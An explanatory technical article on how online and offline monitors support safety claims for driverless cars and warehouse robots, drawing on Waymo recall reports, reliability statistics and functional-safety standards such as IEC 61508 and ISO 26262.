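*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that a crash count would have missed. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, submitted the report to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Some of its cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus, then driven on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The cars already had long-standing features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and some then incorrectly determined that they were in the bus's way.

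The first known event took place on September 22 and led to no citation. Waymo identified it through "field monitoring". In October, engineers analyzing a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. The company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17 and later recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, although no collisions had occurred.

The report also allows a rough comparison of software versions. Waymo knew of 12 related citations, all within the 51 days from September 25 to November 14. At that rate, about five more would be expected in the 23 days between the end of the rollout and the date of the report, but the report lists none. This is only moderate evidence that the fix worked, because schools were closed for part of that time, some citations may have arrived late, and the count includes only those that Waymo attributed to this behavior.

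NHTSA's report doesn't explain what field monitoring involved. The first detection could have come from an automatic check of the logs, an alarm on the car or a person reviewing video.

### Traffic rules as formulas

A monitor can check recorded trajectories for breaches of traffic law only after someone has translated the law into formulas. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to do this. Esterle and colleagues wrote German highway rules in temporal logic, including those on safe distances and overtaking. Maierhofer and colleagues did the same for interstate driving, based on German law and the Vienna Convention, and later for right of way and traffic lights at intersections.

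The wording of the law leaves engineers with choices that affect the count. Suppose a law requires a "sufficient" distance and an engineer interprets this as two seconds of travel, or □ (gap ≥ 2v), where v is the speed of the car behind. At 30 m/s, the gap must be at least 60 m. If another car cuts in 40 m ahead, the car behind violates the formula at once, though its driver did nothing wrong. The engineer could instead require the gap to recover within 5 s:

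□ (gap < 2v → ◇[0,5] gap ≥ 2v)

This version allows the cut-in, but also any tailgating that lasts less than 5 s. The number of violations in a set of recordings could change greatly if the engineer chose 3 s or 8 s instead.

Rules can also conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. Manas and colleagues describe *rulebooks*, which handle such conflicts by ranking rules by priority and allowing a vehicle to break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one. The school-bus fault was a ranking mistake, because the software ranked keeping out of the bus's way above staying still. A checker with only one of these two rules might have approved the behavior.

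Encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers usually start with one part, such as the rules for highway driving. A result with no violations therefore covers only the rules in that part.

### How many failure-free hours are enough

If a fleet has had no failures of some kind, how low can its engineers claim the failure rate is? Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, this probability must be at most 5%:

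e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

If a fleet's failure rate were r per hour or higher, it would run for 3/r hours without a failure at most one time in 20. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours, a fleet therefore needs about 30 million hours without a failure. A single robot would take more than 3,400 years. A fleet of 4,500 vehicles, about the size of Waymo's, would take nine months if every vehicle ran day and night. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or 47 million hours.

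The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The software stays the same.** Waymo's August and November 2025 releases were only eleven weeks apart. The school-bus fault appeared with the August release, so no number of correct stops before then would have ruled it out.
- **The conditions stay the same.** Hours on dry city streets say little about freeways or snow.
- **Failures are independent.** If one badly marked closure misleads five cars, that is closer to one observation than to five.
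- **Someone detects every failure.** If the analysis finds only half of them, a clean record has to be twice as long.

A monitor's quality affects the statistics through the last assumption. A program that checks every trace may find more failures than a count of complaints, but a rule with a loose threshold can miss failures and make a poor record look good.

Engineers can start deploying vehicles before they have proved the full reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad cite *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a small fleet operates first and each period of safe operation justifies a limited amount of further exposure. They also cite methods for applying existing evidence to a new software version, but these require reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

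### What a coarse log hides

Fleet logs often record that something went wrong but not what. Salako and Muhammad measure how much this omission can matter when assessing a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a *false positive*) or fail to intervene when it should (a *false negative*). Let P and Q be the respective probabilities of these errors per decision. The assessor wants to be confident that P + Q is below some bound b.

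In a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two needless stops and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, readers could not tell this case from one with four needless stops or one with four missed dangers.

The study uses *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete *prior*, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs before seeing the data. The conservative method requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can justify. It considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give once the data are taken into account. In the main example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the software meets an engineering target of P + Q ≤ 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor also assumes that neither P nor Q is below 10⁻¹⁵, because no real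 classifier is perfect.

The worst-case confidence then has a simple form:

confidence = 0.9 G / (0.9 G + 0.1 B)

G is the lowest probability of the observed record for any software that meets the target error rate ε, and B is the highest for any software with an error rate above b. With no errors in n decisions, G is about e^(−εn) and B is about e^(−bn). For 95% confidence, n ≈ 0.75/(b − ε). When b = 10⁻⁹, this is about 840 million decisions, compared with 3 billion from the 3/r formula. The difference comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. The log's level of detail makes no difference here, because there are no errors to classify.

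In the second scenario, the monitor makes decisions without error until the assessor reaches 95% confidence, after about 900 billion decisions, and then fails once. The table shows how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence. The last column converts these counts into time for a fleet of 4,500 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock. The same fleet would have taken about 230 days to make the first 900 billion decisions.

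| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed | Time for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One error of unknown type | About 9 billion | 2 days |
| The type of the error, and that P and Q are each at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10 trillion | 7 years |
| The type of the error, and a minimum only for P + Q | No number is enough | Never |

In the first row, the assessor compares software that just meets the target with software slightly worse than b. After so many correct decisions, the two error probabilities are nearly equal, so a single error hardly helps the assessor tell which software is being observed.

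If the assessor knows that the error was a false positive, good software might be software that produces almost nothing but false negatives, with false positives as rare as 10⁻¹⁵, while bad software might produce mostly false positives. The observed error is then about 100,000 times as likely to come from the bad software, and it takes trillions of correct decisions to outweigh it. In the third row, good software might never produce a false positive, so seeing one permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

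A worst-case method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the data and statistical model it is given, so it doesn't automatically allow for detail missing from a coarse log. Salako and Muhammad show that, for any given prior, the result from a log that omits error types is a weighted average of the results for each possible combination of types. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the coarse result may be too optimistic. Their remedy is to calculate the confidence separately for every combination and use the lowest. For two errors of unknown type, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each.

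The size of the gap depends partly on the assumed minimum of 10⁻¹⁵, which is a matter of judgment. With a minimum of 10⁻¹¹, the same formulas would reduce the further evidence needed in the second row from about 15 times the original 900 billion to about three times. The worst-case priors are also extreme, and an assessor could choose them only after seeing the data. Salako and Muhammad accept this but argue that such priors are still consistent with everything the assessor claimed to know. They describe their reliability targets as illustrative and don't convert errors per decision into crashes per mile.

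Successive decisions on the same car aren't independent either. In a further calculation, the assessor has some doubt about independence. The worst-case confidence rises at first as the clean record grows but eventually falls toward zero, because a long run of successes may reflect a long quiet stretch of road. Collecting more data of the same kind can't remove this doubt.

Analysts can obtain the missing detail, but doing so is laborious. In the US Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large field trial of warning systems for connected vehicles, the vehicles recorded data ten times a second with synchronized video. Analysts reviewed the recordings and sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly stayed silent. When a monitor intervenes instead of only warning, analysts also have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.

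### Waymo's crash record and its freeway withdrawal

Waymo has one of the largest records of driverless operation. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites another figure from Waymo, 95% fewer serious crashes.

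Analysts compare a fleet's crashes per mile with an estimated rate for human drivers. The result depends on which human drivers they choose for the comparison, since crash rates vary with the city, the type of road and the time of day. It also depends on counting the same kinds of crash for both groups, because people don't report every minor collision.

A record of 270 million miles is enough to estimate the rate of fairly common events well, but it is still thin evidence about rare ones. If some type of crash had never happened in that distance, the 3/r formula would put its rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US road death rate. The total also combines many software versions, so it describes the fleet's history better than its current release.

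Meanwhile, Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another report by Waymo, covers the spring events in this table, and Rivers gives the autumn counts:

| Date in 2026 | Events | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
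| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | New restrictions, a software recall and a return to freeways from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | A software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a closure | A California ban, a nationwide pause and another recall |

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the last closure was on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told KQED that a separate incident, in which a car apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break, also contributed to its November 11 order. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the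 company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

The low crash rate is consistent with the ban. Rivers reports that the autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. They also took place after the period covered by Waymo's comparison. A count of violations of a rule such as "never drive in a closed lane" would include all 24 events in the table. It would also group the spring and autumn events together, although Waymo's engineers found different causes even among the spring events.

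The autumn figures show how hard it is to confirm a fix quickly. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four to five days. By the 3/r formula, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident after the November 6 update to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes the update as intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered a closed lane. Because all three entered on the same day, they are weaker evidence than three separate failures would be, but the regulator considered them sufficient.

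NHTSA's report on the spring events gives the dates when Waymo's safety committee reviewed them, but not who or what noticed them first. The highway patrol was present at one incident in November. None of this shows whether a monitor on any of the cars raised an alarm.

The report names two causes, which affect monitoring differently. Some cars prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. If such a car had recognized the zone, its log would show the violation, and a monitor could find it online or offline. Other cars may have failed to recognize the zone, and a monitor that relied on their list of detected objects would then report "satisfied", online or offline. Detecting this error requires a second source, such as a schedule of planned closures. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned construction zones and more help from remote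 staff if a car enters one.

Fleet-level responses can be fairly quick. After the events of April 19 and May 18, the committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. Repairing the software took longer. In the school-bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout.

### What companies have to report

Waymo submitted both NHTSA reports under Part 573 of the US vehicle safety regulations. They describe the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Neither contains traces or the number of miles driven with the faulty software. An outside analyst can therefore count the reported events but can't calculate a rate per mile or check the traces against a different rule.

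The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces wider data reporting, standards for staff who assist vehicles remotely, and more ways to enforce the rules. Emergency officials can also declare temporary zones that driverless vehicles must stay out of, or leave if already inside. A company that breaks this rule may have its permit restricted or suspended.

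The emergency-zone rule would be fairly easy to write as a specification, since a vehicle's position and the zone's boundary are both numeric. The specification also needs a deadline for leaving the zone. To check the rule offline, an analyst needs a log that also records when the order reached the company and when it reached each car. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell whether a car ignored the order or never received it.

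Calculating a failure rate requires mileage reports as well as a list of incidents. According to a California State Assembly paper, test vehicles in the state drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 30, 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. If a type of failure had never occurred in 9 million miles, its rate would probably be below one per 3 million miles. But 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, each with its own software, so the combined mileage wouldn't support that claim for any one company.

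## What ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and related standards ask of monitors

A machine has no operating records until it is in use, so manufacturers use standards for *functional safety* to justify putting it into use. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electronics and software working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the ISO 26262 vocabulary volume, limits the standard to series-production road vehicles, so it applies to driverless cars but not to the warehouse robot. The robot's manufacturer would use IEC 61508 or a related machinery standard, such as IEC 62061 or ISO 13849, which both appear in the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*.

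Under both standards, an offline monitor produces evidence. It checks test traces during development and can later search operating records for failures, so an error in it can mislead the engineers. An online monitor can be part of the product itself, as a *safety mechanism*, a function that detects faults or controls failures to reach or keep a safe state, so an error in it can leave a person unprotected.

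"Offline" has other meanings in this field. IEC 61508 calls compilers and test programs "off-line support tools" because engineers use them during development. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" for any monitor that runs as a separate process or on a separate machine, even one that checks live data.

### Editions in force at the end of 2026

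ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are both under revision, but the current editions still apply. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC (2026) lists the third edition as in development after a vote that closed on November 13, 2026, and the 61508 Association expects it to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018. According to ISO, comments on a second working draft of the new edition's vocabulary closed on March 3, 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027. That now looks too early, because a working draft must still go through several rounds of comments and votes.

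### Where runtime verification fits

Neither edition in force lists runtime verification by name or requires monitors generated from formal specifications. Both allow them under broader headings:

| Standard | Offline monitor | Online monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Evaluates test results and finds failures in operating records | Acts as a hardware diagnostic, or as a "diverse monitor" of software |
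| ISO 26262 | Evaluates test results and finds failures in operating records | Acts as a safety mechanism, for example through plausibility checks |

A *diverse monitor* is the closest match to an online monitor generated from a specification. It is a separate program with its own specification that watches the main program and keeps its actions safe, without judging whether they are otherwise correct. At the highest safety level, IEC 61508 highly recommends running the diverse monitor on a separate computer and makes no recommendation for running it on the same computer as the main program.

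The third edition seems unlikely to change this much. IEC's (2026) summary of changes to the software part includes clearer requirements on formal methods and new ones on regression testing and off-line tools, but doesn't mention runtime verification. The hardware part gains requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures (IEC, 2026). These requirements would directly affect online monitors.

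*Using Architectural Runtime Verification for Offline Data Analysis* (Stockmann, Laux and Bodden, 2021) gives a practical example for offline monitoring under ISO 26262. Carmakers test software components one at a time and then integrate them, and some errors appear only after integration. In one car, a side mirror folded only halfway when the driver switched off the ignition. The mirror's controller had passed its own tests, but other controllers had caused it to shut down too soon.

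Stockmann and colleagues record the integrated system's events in a database and check temporal rules against them, such as "the indicators light within 200 ms of someone pressing the hazard switch". Engineers can then check a new theory about a failure against many recorded runs without repeating them. However, every recording can satisfy the rules even if an important branch of the program never runs, so engineers also have to measure code coverage.

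### Safety integrity levels and diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508 has four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. A risk analysis determines which level a safety function needs. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous hardware failures per hour:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
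| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For functions that the machine needs at most once a year, the standard instead limits the probability of failure on demand, and each level's limit is again ten times stricter than the last. *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) uses that scale for a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes.

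The warehouse robot needs its safety stop often, so the hourly scale applies. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the robot from stopping for a person. Suppose the scanner and controller behind the stop have 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 23 years of continuous operation. This rate is in the SIL 1 range.

The manufacturer now adds an online monitor that checks for symptoms such as frozen readings and applies the brakes when it finds one. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failure rate that such checks detect. With 90% coverage:

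- Detected: 0.9 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour
- Undetected: 0.1 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The rate of undetected failures is within the SIL 2 range. This calculation counts every detected failure as harmless, which is true only if the robot reaches a safe state in time. For hardware that operates continuously without a backup, IEC 61508 gives credit for a check only if the time between checks (the *diagnostic test interval*) plus the reaction time is shorter than the time from the failure to possible harm. If the monitor checks the scanner once a minute but the robot could reach someone within a second, the check earns no credit and the rate goes back to 5 × 10⁻⁶. An hourly check of uploaded logs earns no credit here for the same reason, however thorough it is.

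The 90% also has to be measured by the rate of failures, not the number of failure types. If a monitor detects nine types out of ten but the tenth causes half of all dangerous failures, the coverage is 50%. The total also has to include everything the stop depends on. If the brakes add 6 × 10⁻⁷ undetected failures per hour, the sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the SIL 2 range.

### The safe failure fraction

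The failure rate alone doesn't settle the level. IEC 61508's usual method also limits the SIL according to the *safe failure fraction*:

(safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / all failures

A safe failure might be one that makes the robot stop when it doesn't need to. For complex hardware, such as a microprocessor without a backup, a safe failure fraction of 60% to 90% permits at most SIL 1, 90% to 99% permits SIL 2, and 99% or more permits SIL 3. Below 60%, the standard doesn't allow this design for any SIL. If the robot's hardware also has 5 × 10⁻⁶ safe failures per hour, the fraction is (5 + 4.5)/10 = 95%, which permits SIL 2.

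Critics of this measure point out that adding safe failures improves it. Suppose a controller has 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 80% of them detected, and no safe failures. Its fraction is 80%, so the limit is SIL 1. If a worse power supply adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ safe failures per hour, the fraction rises to 90% and the limit to SIL 2, although the robot is no safer and makes more needless stops. The 2010 edition provides a second method that uses reliability data from the field and requires operators to have good failure records.

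### Why the calculation leaves out software errors

Hardware wears out or breaks at times that engineers can treat as random. A software design error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. A second identical computer doesn't protect against this error, because both run the same faulty software.

One aircraft specification confused fuel used with fuel left. A processor running its formula could pass every hardware check and still give wrong warnings. Engineers also can't calculate a coverage figure for software errors in general, because nobody has a complete list of them.

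IEC 61508 therefore deals with design errors through requirements on how engineers specify, write and test the software. Software that meets these requirements has a *systematic capability* from 1 to 4. The robot's SIL 2 stop needs both a low enough hardware failure rate and software with a systematic capability of at least 2. An online monitor may catch the effects of a software error, but this doesn't change the failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

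### Proven in use

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both let manufacturers use past operation as evidence, which the standards call *proven in use*. Offline monitoring can strengthen this evidence considerably, because it can detect failures that nobody noticed and that would otherwise be counted as successes.

The formula for failure-free hours gives 3 million hours, at 95% confidence, to support a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2. A hundred warehouse robots running around the clock would take about 3.4 years to accumulate that many. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence but much lower failure rates. Its strictest level requires 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident, or about 30 years for a fleet of 4,500 cars.

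For a proven in use argument, ISO also requires the candidate's definition and conditions of use to be identical to those of the product already in operation, or to have a "very high degree of commonality" with them. A driverless fleet that updates its driving software every few months will rarely qualify, but a scanner that hasn't changed in ten years might. According to IEC, the annex on proven in use in the third edition of IEC 61508 has new wording, explanations and examples.

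### The time limit for a safety mechanism

ISO 26262 has its own scale, the *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs), which run from A (least strict) to D (strictest). As Salako and Muhammad summarize, engineers assign the level by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in situations where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. The last rating tends to raise the level for driverless cars, because they have no driver to correct a mistake.

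The most important concept for online monitors is the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) describes it as the time limit for detecting and reacting to the fault.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s toward a person standing 2 m away when its scanner freezes. If nothing intervenes, the robot breaks the 0.5 m rule after 1 s, so the interval in this situation is 1 s. The monitor has less time than that, because the robot needs 0.75 m to stop with the brakes assumed earlier and so must start braking within 0.5 s of the freeze. It then slows down and stops 0.5 m from the person, 1.5 s after the freeze.

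A monitor that waits for three repeated readings, at ten readings a second, uses about 0.3 s of that half second. The remaining 0.2 s has to cover the computation, the message to the brakes and the brakes' response. ISO notes that waiting for repeated errors can make detection take longer than the interval between tests.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to split the fault tolerant time interval between detecting a fault and reacting to it, but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). A 2024 paper adds that engineers can record exactly when a fault began, but that current practice relies on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event begins.

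Offline monitoring could help estimate the interval. An engineer could freeze the scanner at a known moment in many simulated runs, with the safety mechanism off, and have an offline monitor find the first violation of □ (d ≥ 0.5) in each recording. The shortest delay between the freeze and the violation would be the estimate. It might still be too long, because the runs may not include the worst situation.

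### A monitor that shares a computer

Stockmann and colleagues describe a car in which a control signal spiked at random. Experienced engineers took a couple of weeks to find the cause. An unrelated component on the same microcontroller used a variable with the same name, and the build process had put both variables in the same memory, so one occasionally overwrote the other. If the overwritten variable had held the distance to a person in a robot's online monitor, the monitor could have wrongly reported "satisfied" as the robot approached that person.

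ISO 26262 uses the term *freedom from interference* for the absence of failures that spread from one component to another. A monitor on a shared computer needs protected memory, guaranteed processor time and checks on the messages it receives. Without evidence of this separation, engineers have to develop all the software on the computer to the strictest ASIL that any part of it needs. They would then have to develop the navigation software to ASIL D just because it shares a computer with a simple ASIL D monitor, which would defeat much of the purpose of a separate monitor.

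*Independence* is a stronger condition. The components must also have no common cause of failure that would break the safety requirement. In ISO's example, a system compares two temperature sensors. If both drift in the same way, the difference between their readings stays small and the system does not detect the fault. A monitor that gets its distance readings from the navigation software, or from the same faulty scanner, will repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. A shared power supply may matter less, provided the brakes engage when the power fails.

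*ASIL decomposition* also requires independence. Two components each meet the same safety requirement, and one or both can follow less strict development rules. For an ASIL D requirement, a manufacturer might develop the monitor and its braking function to ASIL D and the navigation software under ordinary quality management. The monitor and its brakes then have to meet the requirement whatever the navigation software does. According to ISO, decomposition doesn't relax the requirements on random hardware failures.

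A monitor on another machine is more independent but gets less data, and later. Castelino and colleagues therefore suggest checking critical functions on board and using outside monitors for properties that the vehicle can't easily judge alone, such as whether it has missed a pedestrian. For the warehouse robot, this would mean keeping the safety stop on board, preferably on a dedicated controller, and comparing the robots' views of each aisle on a server.

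### When the offline checker is wrong

An offline checker can't make the robot move, but it can let a faulty robot into the warehouse by wrongly reporting that a requirement is satisfied. Suppose a programming error makes a checker skip the first reading in each hourly file. At ten readings a second, it misses one reading in 36,000, so the error could go unnoticed for years and then hide a real violation.

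Under ISO 26262, the required confidence in a tool depends on whether a malfunction could introduce or hide an error, and how likely the engineers are to notice it. The log checker could hide an error. If engineers also review the recordings in another reliable way, the checker may need no further qualification. If its verdict is the only basis for approving a release, they have to qualify the checker, for example by testing it thoroughly or developing it under a safety standard.

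IEC 61508 classifies tools by what their errors can do. It puts a log checker in class T2, for tools that can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the product. A program that generates the code of an on-board monitor belongs in the stricter class T3, because its errors can end up in the robot. A tool such as RTLola could therefore be in either class, depending on whether engineers use it to check logs or to generate the monitor.

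The draft definitions for the third edition (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025) also distinguish *direct verification* of a tool's output, which relies on no other software tool, from *indirect verification*, which relies on at least one. For example, an engineer can verify the checker's output directly by confirming the lowest distance in a short log by hand. Running a second checker is indirect verification and covers far more data, but both checkers could share a library or a wrong specification.

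Engineers can also plant violations in good logs and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 300 out of 300, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of violations of that kind. But if the 300 are placed at random, probably none will fall on the first reading of a file, so the engineers should also plant some at file boundaries, next to gaps and exactly at the 0.5 m threshold.

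### Robots that fail without a fault

A robot can also injure someone while all its parts work as designed. Suppose its scanner points straight ahead at knee height and a worker is lying on the floor to reach under a shelf. The beam passes over the worker, and the scanner correctly measures the distance to the wall. The hardware checks find nothing wrong, and the monitor for the 0.5 m rule reports "satisfied", both online and offline. ISO 26262 does not cover this hazard because it is limited to hazards caused by malfunctions.

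ISO 21448 addresses such *functional insufficiencies* in road vehicles. Salako and Muhammad note that it calls for measures during design, testing and operation. Offline monitoring can help find unknown dangerous situations, but only with data from a second source. A ceiling camera could reveal the worker on the floor, who would never appear in the robot's own log. Once the engineers know about the problem, they can add a lower scanner. Until it is installed, they can use an online monitor to keep the robot out of aisles where people work on the floor.

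ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of a vehicle that use artificial intelligence. An online monitor can check the operating conditions of a network that detects people, as in the German Aerospace Center's flight trials. Offline analysis can then show whether the network is more reliable when the monitor reports acceptable conditions.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, focuses on the argument and evidence for safety and comes closest to calling for runtime verification. Castelino and colleagues report that it recommends runtime monitoring of safety-related faults and violated design assumptions. It also uses *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety argument still holds. For the warehouse robot, one indicator could be how often the scanner first detects a person at less than 2 m. An online monitor can record each case,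 and offline analysis can show whether such cases are becoming more common.

ASTM F3269-21, a standard for aircraft, describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a trusted fallback. Castelino and colleagues describe an arrangement from the standard with monitors at two levels, one around a machine-learning component and one around the larger system. This arrangement can limit the damage from a component that nobody can fully verify, as long as the monitors can detect the danger. If the fallback in the warehouse relied on the same scanner, it would never take over to protect the worker on the floor.

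The third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with artificial intelligence more explicitly. In a draft from BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies directly to one class of AI software and to a second class only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### An assurance case for the warehouse robot

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. For the warehouse robot, the main claim could be that the risk of coming within 0.5 m of a person is acceptably low. If the robot takes up to 0.5 s to start braking and a person walks toward it at 1.5 m/s, it has to react at a distance of 4.25 m. The case could then use both modes as follows:

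| Supporting claim | Online monitoring | Offline monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot reacts early enough | Starts braking when a person is 4.25 m away | Measures the delay and braking in every recorded stop |
| Scanner failures don't leave it blind | Detects frozen or missing readings and brakes | Checks tests with deliberate failures for any that the monitor missed |
| The on-board monitor follows its specification | Reports its own failures where it can | Compares its recorded verdicts with a separate calculation |
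| People behave as the analysis assumed | Records anyone who approaches faster than 1.5 m/s | Counts these cases and looks for unforeseen ones |
| A software update keeps the robot safe | Continues to enforce the 0.5 m rule | Runs old test recordings through the new monitor |

The braking claim shows why the case needs both modes. Suppose wear reduces the braking from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s². The robot then needs 0.94 m to stop instead of 0.75 m, and the person walks another 0.38 m because stopping takes longer. Together, these extra distances exceed the 0.5 m margin, so the robot hits the person even though the distance monitor still starts braking at 4.25 m, as specified.

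The wear can show up in the logs before this happens, because the robot also brakes at shelves and charging stations. An offline monitor could flag any robot whose average braking deceleration falls below 1.4 m/s², and the operator could then repair it or lower its top speed. This check would be far too slow to catch a frozen scanner, but it suits a fault that develops over months.

Adam and colleagues include a similar loop for their farm robot. Monitors on the robot trigger responses such as stopping or raising an alarm, and engineers then search the recorded data for near misses and revise their models and requirements. Each revision can require changes to other parts of the argument. For example, if the logs show people running at 3 m/s, the reaction distance rises from 4.25 m to 6.5 m, which may exceed the scanner's range.

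Some claims also depend on the company that runs the warehouse, because a manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will rearrange the shelves or skip brake maintenance. A US standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, addresses users' responsibilities in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). The assurance case should therefore state who reviews the offline results and who has the authority to take a robot out of service.

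### Does a monitor add more risk than it removes?

An online monitor adds code and wiring that can themselves fail. It can cause needless stops and new collisions, and it can also fail silently, so that people rely on protection that no longer exists.

A common argument is that a monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a separate safety function for a nuclear inspection robot. Its only rule is to stop the robot immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. They used a model checker to examine every possible behavior of the program that makes this decision, which would be impractical for the whole navigation system.

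Their proof covers the decision to stop, but not the sensors, the ROS communication between programs, or whether 5 cm is enough. With the warehouse robot's brakes, a robot could stop within 5 cm only from speeds below 0.39 m/s, even with no delay. The monitor is simple enough to verify, but the safety argument must also account for the physics and the unverified software.

Whether adding a monitor is worthwhile depends heavily on how independent its failures are from those of the software it checks. Suppose the navigation software gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in a million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous commands come from a scanner error that also causes the monitor to miss them, one gets through about every 20,000 hours. That rate is still 20 times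 lower than with no monitor, but about 50 times higher than if the failures were independent.

A monitor's silent failure can go unnoticed until the navigation software also makes a mistake. ISO 26262 counts this combination, one fault in a component and another in its safety mechanism, among *dual-point failures*. Regular tests reduce the time a failed monitor goes undetected. If the monitor fails silently at a rate of λ per hour and the operator tests it every T hours, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, this is 0.2% for a yearly test and 0.0002% for a test before each eight-hour shift. The test could feed the monitor a false reading of 0.4 m while the robot is parked and check that the brakes engage.

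Offline monitoring can support these tests at little extra risk by checking the logs for shifts in which the test didn't run or the monitor stopped reporting. The argument from simplicity is much weaker for monitors that are large neural networks. Engineers can't verify such a network as they would a single distance rule, so adding one may leave them with two components they don't fully understand.
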